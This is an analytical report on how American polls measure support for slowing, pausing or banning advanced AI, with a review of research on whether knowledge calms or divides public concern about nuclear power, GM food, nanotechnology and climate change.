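Even the winning theme, jobs, may not bring people into politics. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger from AI to political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

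## Polls on slowing, pausing or banning advanced AI

The wording of a question about AI policy sometimes has little effect on the answers. In April 2023 YouGov tested three wordings of a question about the six-month pause that technology leaders had just called for in an open letter. It randomly assigned each of the 1,000 adult citizens in its second poll that month to one version.

| What people read before the question | Support | Oppose | Net |
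|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 22% | +35 |
| The letter, its 1,000 signatories and their fears | 61% | 19% | +42 |
| The same, plus the critics' reply | 60% | 20% | +40 |

All three groups then said whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Those given the third version had also read that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits".

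About 333 people answered each version, so the margin of error for each is 1.96 × √(0.25/333), or about 5.4 points. The margin for the difference between two versions is √2 times that, or 7.6 points. The signatories' case seemed to add four points of support, but its real effect could have been anywhere from about −4 to +12 points. The experiment therefore rules out a very large wording effect but not a modest one. YouGov would have needed around 1,200 people per version to reduce the margin for a difference to four points.

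Support for the version with only the signatories' case fell from 69% to 61% between YouGov's two polls, so something other than wording probably had a bigger effect. The arguments also had little room to change people's answers, because all three groups judged the same proposal, a short pause on only "some kinds" of AI, with no stated cost or means of enforcement. By contrast, the sponsors of the two polls on California's SB 1047 described the bill itself differently, and their results were 57 points apart.

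A split-ballot experiment also can't detect an influence that all the versions share. Everyone in YouGov's second poll answered questions about human extinction before the one about a pause. If those questions made a pause more attractive, they did so in all three groups.

Later that month Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and found 51% support and 25% opposition, with 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know. Its question mentioned "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and included the view of other technology leaders who disagreed. Rethink Priorities suggests that this more neutral framing may explain the lower support. But YouGov's third version was also balanced, and it found 60% support.

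The neutral option may also have contributed, but it can't explain the whole difference. About 20% of YouGov's respondents had already declined to take a side, so the undecided share rose by only about four points. Opposition was also higher in the Rethink Priorities poll, and a neutral option should lower opposition if it has any effect on it. Opposition may have been higher because the critics were technology leaders too, or because people on Prolific, where Rethink Priorities recruited, liked AI more than YouGov's panel did.

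Fear of extinction does not fully explain support for a pause. In the Rethink Priorities poll, the oldest respondents seemed the most supportive of a pause, yet they were the least likely to think AI might cause extinction. Women were more supportive than men but more doubtful that AI would ever become more intelligent than people.

### How 5% became 95%

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a survey of 2,000 American adults alongside a call to prohibit superintelligence. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report on the survey by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, shows how much respondents read before giving their views.

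The survey defined "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Its examples included scientific discoveries beyond human reach, plans that could "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations", and AI that improves itself. Respondents also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build such systems, and that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Finally, they read that proponents expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks".

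If Bryson Gillette asked its questions in the order of its report, people rated six benefits and six risks, including human extinction, as reasons for or against developing superhuman AI before they said how it should be developed. The benefits and risks got equal space, but by then people had spent several minutes on a technology that many of them had probably never considered.

Bryson Gillette sorted the answers into three groups: 64% "not bought in", 16% "ambiguous" and 16% "bought in". The table splits two of these groups further, using figures from Bryson Gillette's report and from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

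| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | about 34% |
| "Ambiguous" | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| None of these | about 4% |

The figures marked "about" come from subtraction, so rounding may have shifted them by a point. The 64% combines support for a permanent ban with support for a conditional one, neither of which had a majority on its own.

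In its summary, the institute says the 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but further down it says they want AI developed "as quickly as possible", which is a different opinion. Companies already develop AI as part of their normal business, so it is at least as reasonable to count the 11% who chose that answer as supporters of the status quo. Adding them would bring the total to 16%.

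*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release for the institute's campaign, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% is everyone who did not choose the fastest option, including people who wanted companies to carry on as normal, people in the ambiguous group and people who gave none of the answers. The same method would imply that 70% of Americans don't want a permanent ban on superintelligence, because only 30% chose one.

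Some of those extra people may well dislike a race, since someone can be happy for companies to develop superhuman AI at an ordinary pace and still object to them racing to build it. The share of Americans who don't want a race could therefore be anywhere between 64% and 95%, but Tegmark quoted 95% as if the survey had measured it.

People could also support more than one approach when they rated each separately. In the same survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe, so at least 37% supported both. These respondents may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, or may have approved of any proposal that sounded cautious.

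Unrestricted development also got more support when people rated it by itself. Among the 15% of respondents who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can do, 39% supported it. Those supporters alone make up about 6% of the whole sample, more than the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible".

### Slowing down or stopping

Support for stopping AI development falls when pollsters also offer "slow down" as an answer. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked people what American AI companies should do and gave them four options. 30% chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose slowing down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer.

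The 30% in Quinnipiac's poll is less than half the 64% who supported an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey, probably because many people who would rather slow down will support a pause when it is the only proposal offered. The 64% therefore includes everyone who finds a pause acceptable, not just those who would choose it over the other options on Quinnipiac's list. Opinion could also have changed in the year between the surveys, but the many worrying news stories about AI just before Quinnipiac's poll should have raised support for stopping.

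CBS News summarized its September poll as showing that Americans "want to slow development but not stop it", which fits the first choices people gave in Quinnipiac's poll. Someone whose first choice is slowing down may still prefer a temporary stop to continuing at the present speed, so these results don't show that most people would oppose one.

Other pollsters ask only whether AI is developing at the right speed. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

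Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same main result for February as the AP-NORC poll does for September, with 63% saying "too quickly". But Pew offered a "not sure" option, which AP-NORC did not. In the Pew survey, 16% chose it, while 19% called the pace about right and 2% too slow. If opinion was the same in both months, "not sure" was chosen almost entirely by people who would otherwise have accepted the pace or wanted it faster, and those who thought AI was moving too fast seem to have been surer of their answer. Alternatively, the "too fast" share may have risen between February and September, and the missing option may have made no difference to it. A split-ballot experiment that offered "not sure" to only half the respondents could settle which explanation is right.

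Someone who says AI is developing too fast isn't committed to any remedy. They could still oppose every law that might slow AI down, perhaps because they distrust the government more than the companies. Labow reports that 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job of handling AI.

### Adding a cost, a condition or a rival

Pollsters often try to make a question more demanding by mentioning a drawback. Quinnipiac asked whether the government should require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and found 86% for and 9% against. In AP-NORC's poll that same month, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, so most people would see a slowdown as a benefit. Only the minority who are content with the pace or want it faster would have seen it as a drawback, so the 86% is weak evidence that support would survive a sacrifice.

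In the Harris poll in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted AI quickly, even if that meant mistakes. This is a fairer trade-off than Quinnipiac's because each option has a drawback, and people might care about delayed breakthroughs. However, "breakthroughs" is vague and nobody likes mistakes.

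A tougher question would name a benefit that people already want from AI. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas where the Annenberg Public Policy Center found more positive than negative expectations. A pollster could ask whether companies should slow down even if that delayed new cancer treatments by five years, and randomly vary the delay across respondents. The delay at which support fell below half would measure people's priorities far better than another poll showing majority support for safety.

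A condition such as "until it is proven safe" has the opposite problem, because it removes a drawback. People who reject the statement have to accept building something that nobody has shown to be safe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 82% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026 agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they could show that it can be controlled. That is 18 points more than the Future of Life Institute's 64%. The AI Policy Institute, which had backed SB 1047, offered no competing policy on this question and used an agree/disagree format, so agreement bias may have raised the figure.

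The condition also groups together people who want very different things. Some may be supporting a short delay because they expect companies to prove control within a year, while others who give the same answer may be supporting a permanent ban because they think such proof is impossible. A question would separate these groups if it specified who would judge the evidence and how small the remaining risk would have to be.

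Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The split is almost the same as in the Harris poll, which did not give people a rival country as a reason to want speed.

The Fox News poll presented China as a reason to go fast, but its careful option didn't suggest that caution might give China the lead. Voters who believed that America could be careful and stay ahead had no reason to choose speed, so the result doesn't show that eight in ten would accept falling behind China.

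AP-NORC asked about the two goals separately, and about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. So at least three in ten rated control highly but not competition. People who rated both highly would disagree about a slowdown, and separate ratings don't show which goal they would give up.

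Support also depends on who would make the rules. In 2025 Gallup found that 97% of Americans thought AI safety should be subject to rules and regulations, but only 54% said the US government should create rules for the companies. 53% wanted companies to create a shared set of rules. A politician who quotes the 97% as support for a federal law is counting people who may prefer that the industry regulate itself.

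Net support for a federal AI agency (support minus opposition) can differ widely between polls that find almost the same level of support. Rethink Priorities cites a Monmouth University poll from January 2023 in which 55% favoured an agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 41% opposed it. That July, a YouGov poll in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) found 56% of voters for a federal agency and 14% against. Net support was +14 in January and +42 in July because the share taking no side was 4% in the first poll and 30% in the second.

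Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports one of the smaller majorities for caution. In August 2026, 59% wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Each option included a reason, but people who wanted moderate regulation had no obvious answer to choose.

The results follow a rough order, from answers that ask for very little to answers that ask for a full stop.

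| Poll | Cautious answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | AI safety should be subject to rules | 97% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Require independent safety standards, even if AI slows down | 86% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies show it can be controlled | 82% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful approach, not a rapid one to stay ahead of China | about 80% |
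| Axios Harris, 2025 | Slow and right, even if breakthroughs are delayed | 77% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stop or slow down | 77% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | No superhuman AI, at least until it is safe | 64% |
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Strict regulation | 59% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI | 30% |
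| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% |

Most respondents favor caution in every poll here, whether or not the question mentions a drawback or a rival. Few want faster development, however the question is worded. In the July 2023 YouGov poll, 8% wanted to speed AI up and 72% wanted to slow it down. In later polls, 5% wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and the shares calling the pace too slow were 2% and 8%. Support for a complete stop is much less certain, because it reaches a majority only when people can't choose a milder option.

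Quinnipiac's four-way question gives the best idea of which policy would win a vote. If everyone prefers the policy closest to their first choice, slowing down would beat carrying on by 77% to at most 23%, because people who want a stop would back a slowdown instead. Slowing down would also beat a stop, since it leads 47% to 30% as a first choice and would gain the people who wanted neither. But Quinnipiac didn't tell respondents how much slower "slow down" meant, so the 47% may include both people who want a few extra weeks of testing and people who want a ten-year delay.

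## Knowledge and concern about nuclear power, GM food, nanotechnology and climate change

Scientists and governments have long hoped that people who object to a new technology would accept it if they understood it better. Researchers call this idea the deficit model, because it blames opposition on a lack of knowledge. If it is right, education could largely resolve public concern, and polls of poorly informed people mostly measure their ignorance. AI has been a public issue for only a few years, but researchers have decades of evidence from nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food and other technologies.

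Some researchers measure knowledge with a quiz, while others ask people how much they think they know, and the two measures can correlate with concern in opposite directions. These correlations don't show whether knowledge changed people's views or something else, such as schooling or politics, affected both. Only an experiment that randomly assigns who receives information can show how that information affects people's views.

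### A small link that depends on the topic

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) was the widest test of the deficit model before 2010. It combined 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries, conducted from 1989 to 2004. Most included a true-or-false quiz on general science, with statements such as "all radioactivity is man-made", and the rest had a quiz on biology and genetics.

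For each survey, Allum and colleagues estimated how attitudes varied with quiz scores among people of the same sex, age and education:

attitude = b₀ + b₁ × knowledge + b₂ × sex + b₃ × age + b₄ × education + error

The coefficient b₁ measures the link between knowledge and attitude. It averaged 0.08, so someone whose quiz score was one standard deviation above average was 0.08 standard deviations more favourable to science and technology. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 53rd.

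The topics differ widely, which the average does not show. The table gives sums of the coefficients from the model that Allum and colleagues fitted to all the surveys.

| Attitude towards | Link with general science quiz | Link with biology and genetics quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | no data |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| GM food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
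| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

People who knew more general science were hardly more favourable to GM food than others. Knowledge about genes was more closely linked to support, though the link was still small. This suggests that knowledge matters most when it concerns the technology in question.

One statement in those surveys was that modern science will solve environmental problems "with little change to our way of life". People may disagree with that simply because they know more about the environment, so the negative figure for environmental science may not mean that knowledge made anyone hostile.

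An average link near zero between knowledge and attitudes can also arise either because knowledge makes no difference or because it pushes people in opposite directions. Allum and colleagues cite a British study in which some well-informed people held very positive views of agricultural biotechnology and others held very negative ones. Sturgis and Allum (2004) had already argued that knowledge clearly matters for attitudes to science, but that it interacts with other influences that the deficit model leaves out.

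Allum and colleagues found that national income had no effect on the link between knowledge and favourable attitudes, and differences between countries accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their results. A smaller 1994 study of 11 European countries had found a weaker link in the richest and poorest countries than in those between.

Most of those countries were rich or middle-income democracies. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used 2018 interviews with 149,014 people in 144 countries. People who knew more about science were more positive about it in every country except Morocco, and the average link was 0.16, close to the 0.14 in the earlier study.

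The 2024 measure of knowledge was weak, though. It combined three questions: whether studying diseases is part of science, how well people had understood a definition of science that the interviewer had just read to them, and whether they had ever heard of a vaccine. To measure attitudes, interviewers asked whether scientists' work benefits people and will improve life for the next generation. Someone who has never heard of a vaccine has had little chance to see that benefit, so the link between knowledge and attitudes may partly reflect access to medicine.

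Sturgis and colleagues also asked people how much they knew about science. Those who said they knew more were again more positive, even when compared with people who had the same score on the knowledge questions. Measured and self-rated knowledge are therefore both linked to more positive attitudes towards science in general, but the two differ in how they relate to attitudes towards GM food.

### Nuclear power and the risks that death tolls leave out

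In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies, in a study described in *Rating the Risks*. The least risky item got a score of 10, and an item 20 times as risky got 200. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power riskiest. Members of the Active Club, a service club, ranked it eighth. A group of experts considered it much less risky than any of the other groups did.

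Slovic's team found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' risk ratings correlated so closely with these estimates that the experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean "deaths per year". Lay people's ratings correlated with the estimates only moderately.

For nuclear power, much of the difference came from the possibility of disaster. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it were about 2 million to one in a year with 100 reactors running.

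Some of the public's estimates surely reflected ignorance, as a supporter of the deficit model would argue. But respondents may have counted people who die of cancer years later, whom "prompt" deaths exclude. The experts' figures were also less certain than they looked. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report that official reviewers were "certain" the Reactor Safety Study had understated its margins of error.

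They give other examples of overconfident experts, including seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but all seven ranges missed it.

People also care about aspects of a risk that a death toll leaves out. When Slovic's team asked people to rate risks on nine such characteristics, nuclear power scored at or near the worst on all of them. Respondents dreaded its dangers and saw them as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but respondents dreaded them less and considered them more familiar and more voluntary.

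The researchers could predict the ratings of League members and students almost perfectly from two of these characteristics, dread and the chance that a mishap would be fatal, together with people's estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts' ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. Teaching people how few die from nuclear power in an ordinary year may therefore do little to reassure them, because they worry about a disastrous one.

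Slovic (2012) reports in *The perception gap* that most radiation experts see nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, but see medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas, as more risky. A general ignorance of radiation would not by itself explain both differences. Slovic argues that acceptance of a risk also depends on factors such as trust.

Comparing experts with the public is also a poor way to test how knowledge affects attitudes, because the two groups differ in much more than knowledge. People who already like a technology may be more likely to choose a career in it, and working in an industry can make its safety procedures seem more reliable. The surveys in the 2008 meta-analysis compared members of the public with one another, and the correlation between science knowledge and support for nuclear power was only 0.12.

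Information can frighten people as well as calm them. Slovic and colleagues describe a mental shortcut called availability, in which people judge an event to be likely if they can easily remember or imagine it. Merely discussing a remote danger makes it easier to imagine, whatever the evidence about its probability. For example, leading researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, drew attention to the remote risk that new organisms might escape and cause contamination. People first praised them for being responsible, but the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and the researchers soon came under attack.

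People who follow the news don't get a representative sample of dangers either. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many Americans as homicides did, but two newspapers Slovic's team examined ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on diseases. People's estimates of how often each cause killed correlated with the number of deaths those papers reported, at 0.89 and 0.85 after allowing for the true death rates. Slovic and colleagues point out that newspapers may also follow their readers' interests, so the correlations don't prove that coverage caused the mistakes. Still, a reader could learn many true facts from these papers and badly misjudge how often each cause kills.

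### GM food, where opponents think they know more

GM food seems to support the deficit model. In a Pew survey, 88% of scientists but only 37% of the American public thought it was safe to eat, the widest gap on any topic in the survey. In 2019 Philip Fernbach of the University of Colorado and his colleagues reported that the most extreme opponents knew the least about science and genetics but thought they knew the most about GM food.

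Their first study surveyed 501 American adults. Participants rated their opposition to and concern about GM food from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score. Participants then rated how well they understood GM food and answered 15 true-or-false questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. Confident answers earned three points if right and lost three if wrong, so total scores could range from −45 to 45.

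Each extra point of opposition was associated with a quiz score 1.35 points lower and self-rated understanding 0.26 points higher. From the lowest to the highest level of opposition, quiz scores fell by about eight points on a 90-point range, while self-rated understanding rose by about 1.6 points on a seven-point scale.

The pattern is real but weak. The published test statistics imply that quiz scores accounted for only about 4% of the variation in opposition, and self-ratings for less than 9%, so many strong opponents must have done well on the quiz and many people with no objection to GM food must have done badly. Self-ratings also didn't rise with opposition across the whole scale, because people with almost no opposition rated their understanding higher than those with a little.

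The order of the questions is unlikely to explain the high self-ratings. Participants said how opposed they were before they rated their understanding, and someone who has just declared extreme opposition may feel obliged to claim a good grasp of the subject. But when Fernbach's team repeated the survey with 537 other people and asked about understanding first, the results were almost identical.

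Results from Europe supported only part of the finding. The team analysed samples of 540 Americans, 519 Germans and 500 French people. In all three countries, stronger opponents rated their own knowledge higher, but they scored clearly lower on the quiz only in the United States. A separate European survey from 2005 showed lower scores among stronger opponents in 20 of 25 countries, but the correlations were weak, at −0.16 in France and −0.18 in Germany. Among the strongest American opponents, those who knew less rated their knowledge higher, a pattern that did not appear in France or Germany.

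These surveys can't show whether ignorance leads to opposition. People who dislike GM food may avoid reading about how it works, or a third factor, such as a strong preference for natural food, may affect both knowledge and opposition. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to teach people about GM food and measure whether their opposition changes.

*Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues, 2019) reports three surveys. In the American one, 677 people took a 14-question quiz on GM food and a general science quiz. The link with favourable attitudes to GM food was 0.22 for knowledge of GM food and 0.14 for general science. Knowledge of GM food was also linked to favourable attitudes in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where general science knowledge made no clear difference once the researchers had allowed for knowledge of GM food. But a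 preference for natural food had a much stronger, negative link with attitudes than either quiz score did, at −0.50 in the American survey.

For the experiment, McPhetres and colleagues recruited 231 American students and randomly assigned them to three weeks of short online lessons. One group learned about genes, DNA and how scientists modify crops, while the other learned about nutrition. The lessons on GM technology included no claims that GM food was safe or dangerous, and they encouraged students to make up their own minds. The table shows the average scores of the 160 students in the main analysis.

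| Measure | GM lessons, before and after | Nutrition lessons, before and after | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to GM food | 4.60 → 5.06 | 4.52 → 4.55 | +0.43 |
| Perceived risk of GM food | 3.67 → 3.07 | 3.64 → 3.52 | −0.48 |
| Correct answers on GM quiz, out of 14 | 4.77 → 6.32 | 4.48 → 5.20 | +0.83 |

A University of Rochester article on the experiment reports that 68% of those who took the GM lessons said they would definitely eat GM food, compared with 48% of the others.

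Because the researchers assigned the lessons at random, this experiment is the best evidence for the deficit model in any of these cases. But it isn't clear that the facts themselves changed people's attitudes. The GM lessons raised quiz scores by about a third of a standard deviation more than the nutrition lessons did, a difference of less than one question. If knowledge affected attitudes as strongly as the American survey suggests, with a coefficient of 0.22, attitudes should have improved by 0.22 × 0.33, or about 0.07 standard deviations. They improved by about 0.35, roughly five times as much.

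Either the quiz missed much of what students learned, or part of the change came from something else, such as growing used to the subject or guessing what the researchers hoped to find. An association test, which measures how quickly people connect GM food with pleasant or unpleasant words, showed no change in either group. The researchers took their last measurements in the fifth week, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

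Reassurance may work less well than explanation. McPhetres and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which opinion became more polarised after researchers told people that GM food carried little risk or listed its benefits. No experiment here randomly assigned people to either reassurance or neutral lessons, so the difference in results could come from who took part or when the studies were done. Still, people who suspect a sales pitch would plausibly resist it.

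Fernbach's team suspected that extreme opponents would be the hardest to teach, because they already think they understand the subject. In the student experiment, the lessons changed the views of people who began with negative attitudes about as much as anyone else's. The experiment is a weak test of how committed opponents would react, because it had so few students and some of them may have been only mildly opposed.

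### Nanotechnology and the effect of balanced information

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, gave researchers a chance to study opinion on a technology about which few people had a settled view. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues report in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* that people readily judged whether its risks outweighed its benefits, although they knew little about it. Many of these answers were probably non-attitudes, meaning that people formed them on the spot when asked.

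Polls found that the few people who said they knew about nanotechnology were much more likely than others to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some commentators inferred that support would grow as more people heard of it, a prediction known as the familiarity hypothesis. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) tested this prediction in an experiment on about 1,850 Americans. Some participants read balanced information about risks and benefits, and others read none.

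Kahan's team was testing a rival theory, cultural cognition, according to which people judge risks in ways that fit their groups' values. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* explains that people with individualistic values tend to dismiss environmental and technological risks because taking them seriously would justify restricting commerce and industry, which they admire. The researchers measure values on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualistic to communitarian. People with communitarian values think the group should look after its members.

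The information affected participants differently depending on their values. Compared with people who had read nothing, those with hierarchical and individualistic values became more likely to think that the benefits outweighed the risks, while those with egalitarian and communitarian values became more likely to think the opposite. Because the researchers chose at random who would read the information, it must have caused the division.

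In the polls, people who said they knew about nanotechnology were more likely to support it. This was partly because they tended to be hierarchical and individualistic, which inclined them to support it regardless of what they knew.

In a hypothetical example, half the public is enthusiastic about technology and half is wary. About nanotechnology, 30% of the enthusiasts and 10% of the wary have read something. Whether or not they have read about it, 80% of the enthusiasts and 40% of the wary favour it. Enthusiasts outnumber the wary by three to one among those who have read about it, so 70% of that group are in favour, compared with about 58% of everyone else. A poll would find support 12 points higher among people who had read about nanotechnology, although reading had changed nobody's mind.

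The experiment is good evidence against the familiarity hypothesis, but participants read one short text and gave their opinions straight away. In ordinary life people would learn about nanotechnology over months, from friends, products and the news, and many would never hear the arguments against it. The experiment shows that balanced information can divide people by values, but it doesn't show that the public was going to split over nanotechnology.

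### Climate change and the divided experts at arithmetic

For climate change, the deficit model makes the opposite prediction. People who understand more science should worry more, because most climate scientists regard the risk as serious. Kahan's team tested this in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012) by surveying 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk from 0 to 10 and took tests of science knowledge and numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers.

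People who scored higher on science knowledge and numeracy were slightly less concerned on average, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.09 respectively. But among egalitarian communitarians, people with higher scores were somewhat more concerned, while among hierarchical individualists they were less concerned. The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among people with the highest scores.

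The survey compared different people at one moment, so it doesn't show that taking a statistics course would push anyone further from the other side. McPhetres and colleagues cite experiments in which short videos about how climate change works changed attitudes. Someone can know a lot about electrons and percentages without knowing how carbon dioxide traps heat.

Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff examined a wider range of issues in 2017, using data from the American General Social Survey. They looked at people's education, the science courses they had taken and their scores on a science quiz. Better educated people were more divided by politics and religion on stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution, and more divided by politics on climate change. Drummond and Fischhoff found little evidence of either kind of division on nanotechnology and GM food.

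Political groups can be more divided among people who know more science even when those people are closer to the scientific consensus in both groups. On most of the issues, people who knew more science were closer to the consensus overall, but the link was weaker in the political group that tended to reject the consensus. Suppose acceptance of a finding rises with education from 60% to 90% among liberals and from 50% to 60% among conservatives. The gap then triples, from 10 points to 30. Climate change was the only issue on which conservatives who knew more science were further from the consensus.

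Fernbach's team partly reproduced the climate result. In a survey of 499 Americans that matched their first GM study, neither quiz scores nor self-ratings had a clear link with rejecting the consensus on climate change. Liberals and moderates who knew less were more likely to reject it. Conservatives who knew more tended to reject it more, as in the earlier studies, but this trend was small enough to be chance. The link between knowledge and opposition to GM food was the same whatever people's politics.

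### Why well-informed people disagree

Kahan's team attributes the division over climate change to motivated reasoning, in which people use their intelligence to defend a conclusion they want to reach. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends by disagreeing with everyone at church or work. People who are good with numbers can find more flaws in evidence their group dislikes. This would explain why division is greater among more numerate people, since numeracy is a skill rather than knowledge about the climate.

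However, neither the climate survey nor the General Social Survey measured how people reasoned. The same results could appear if people relied on different sources. Hardly anyone can check a climate model, so most people depend on sources they trust, and those who are more interested in a subject hear more from those sources. The views of two interested people who trust different sources could therefore diverge even if neither wanted to protect their group. Drummond and Fischhoff found that people with more trust in scientists were more likely to accept the scientific view on all six issues. This fits the explanation, although people may also trust scientists because they agree with them.

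Prior beliefs might explain the results of the nanotechnology experiment, but different reading habits can't, since everyone in the information group read the same text. People who think companies usually hide the dangers of their products have a reason to pay more attention to the paragraph about risks, while people who think campaigners usually exaggerate have a reason to discount it.

The mathematics of updating beliefs shows what this explanation requires. Suppose Ann thinks a technology has an 80% chance of being dangerous, and Bob thinks the chance is 20%. Both read a report warning against it. If they agree that such a report is four times as likely to appear when a technology is dangerous as when it is safe, each should multiply their odds of danger by four. Ann's odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or about 94%. Bob's rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points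 to 44.

People with different starting points therefore move further apart only if they also disagree about what the evidence means. If Bob thinks the report's authors mostly attack safe technologies to get attention, he may consider the report twice as likely to appear when a technology is safe as when it isn't. His odds then halve to 1 to 8, and his estimate drops to 11%. The gap grows to 83 points, and both have updated correctly given what they believe about the authors.

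Bob may have learned from experience to distrust those authors, or he may have decided they were unreliable because he disliked their conclusion. Only the second is motivated reasoning, and his survey answer doesn't show which happened. An experiment could help distinguish them by paying some participants for accurate judgements about evidence with a known answer. If payment reduced the division, some of it must have come from motives other than accuracy. If payment made no difference, honest disagreement about sources or prior beliefs would become a more plausible explanation.

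### When knowledge calms, alarms or divides

The four technologies give different answers partly because researchers have measured knowledge in different ways. The table separates them.

| Technology | People with higher quiz scores | People who say they know more | People given information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Slightly more favourable | No result here | No experiment here |
| GM food | Slightly more favourable, mainly if the quiz covers genetics | More opposed | More favourable after neutral lessons, more polarised after reassurance |
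| Nanotechnology | Closer to the scientific consensus | More favourable | Divided by values |
| Climate change | Little different overall, but more divided | No clear difference | Changed their attitudes after videos on how it works |

Self-rated knowledge is a poor substitute for the other measures. It is associated with support for nanotechnology and opposition to GM food. If a poll uses self-ratings and finds that "informed" people are more or less worried than others, the difference may only reflect the views of people who are confident in their knowledge.

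Knowledge seems most likely to calm people when their worry rests on a mistake about how the technology works, the explanation doesn't push them towards a conclusion, and political groups haven't taken sides. GM food in the United States met all these conditions in the student experiment. Correcting mistakes will do less to calm people who object that a danger is involuntary or catastrophic, as many did about nuclear power, because the facts may confirm their objection.

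Information is more likely to alarm people when it makes a danger easier to imagine, as happened with recombinant DNA, or when the danger is real and people had underestimated it. Sturgis and colleagues illustrate the second case with a study of biofuels in which people who knew more about the underlying science saw greater risks. In such cases, greater concern can be a sign that people have understood the subject.

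People are most likely to divide over an issue when they can connect the facts with values or loyalties they already have. For climate change, politicians and the media had made that connection for most Americans long before Kahan's team surveyed them. For nanotechnology, participants seem to have needed only a balanced text to make it themselves. Yet Drummond and Fischhoff found little sign of the same split in national surveys from around that time. Most people in those surveys had probably never read both sides of the argument, and no political party had given them a reason to.

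## Whether knowing more about AI raises or divides concern

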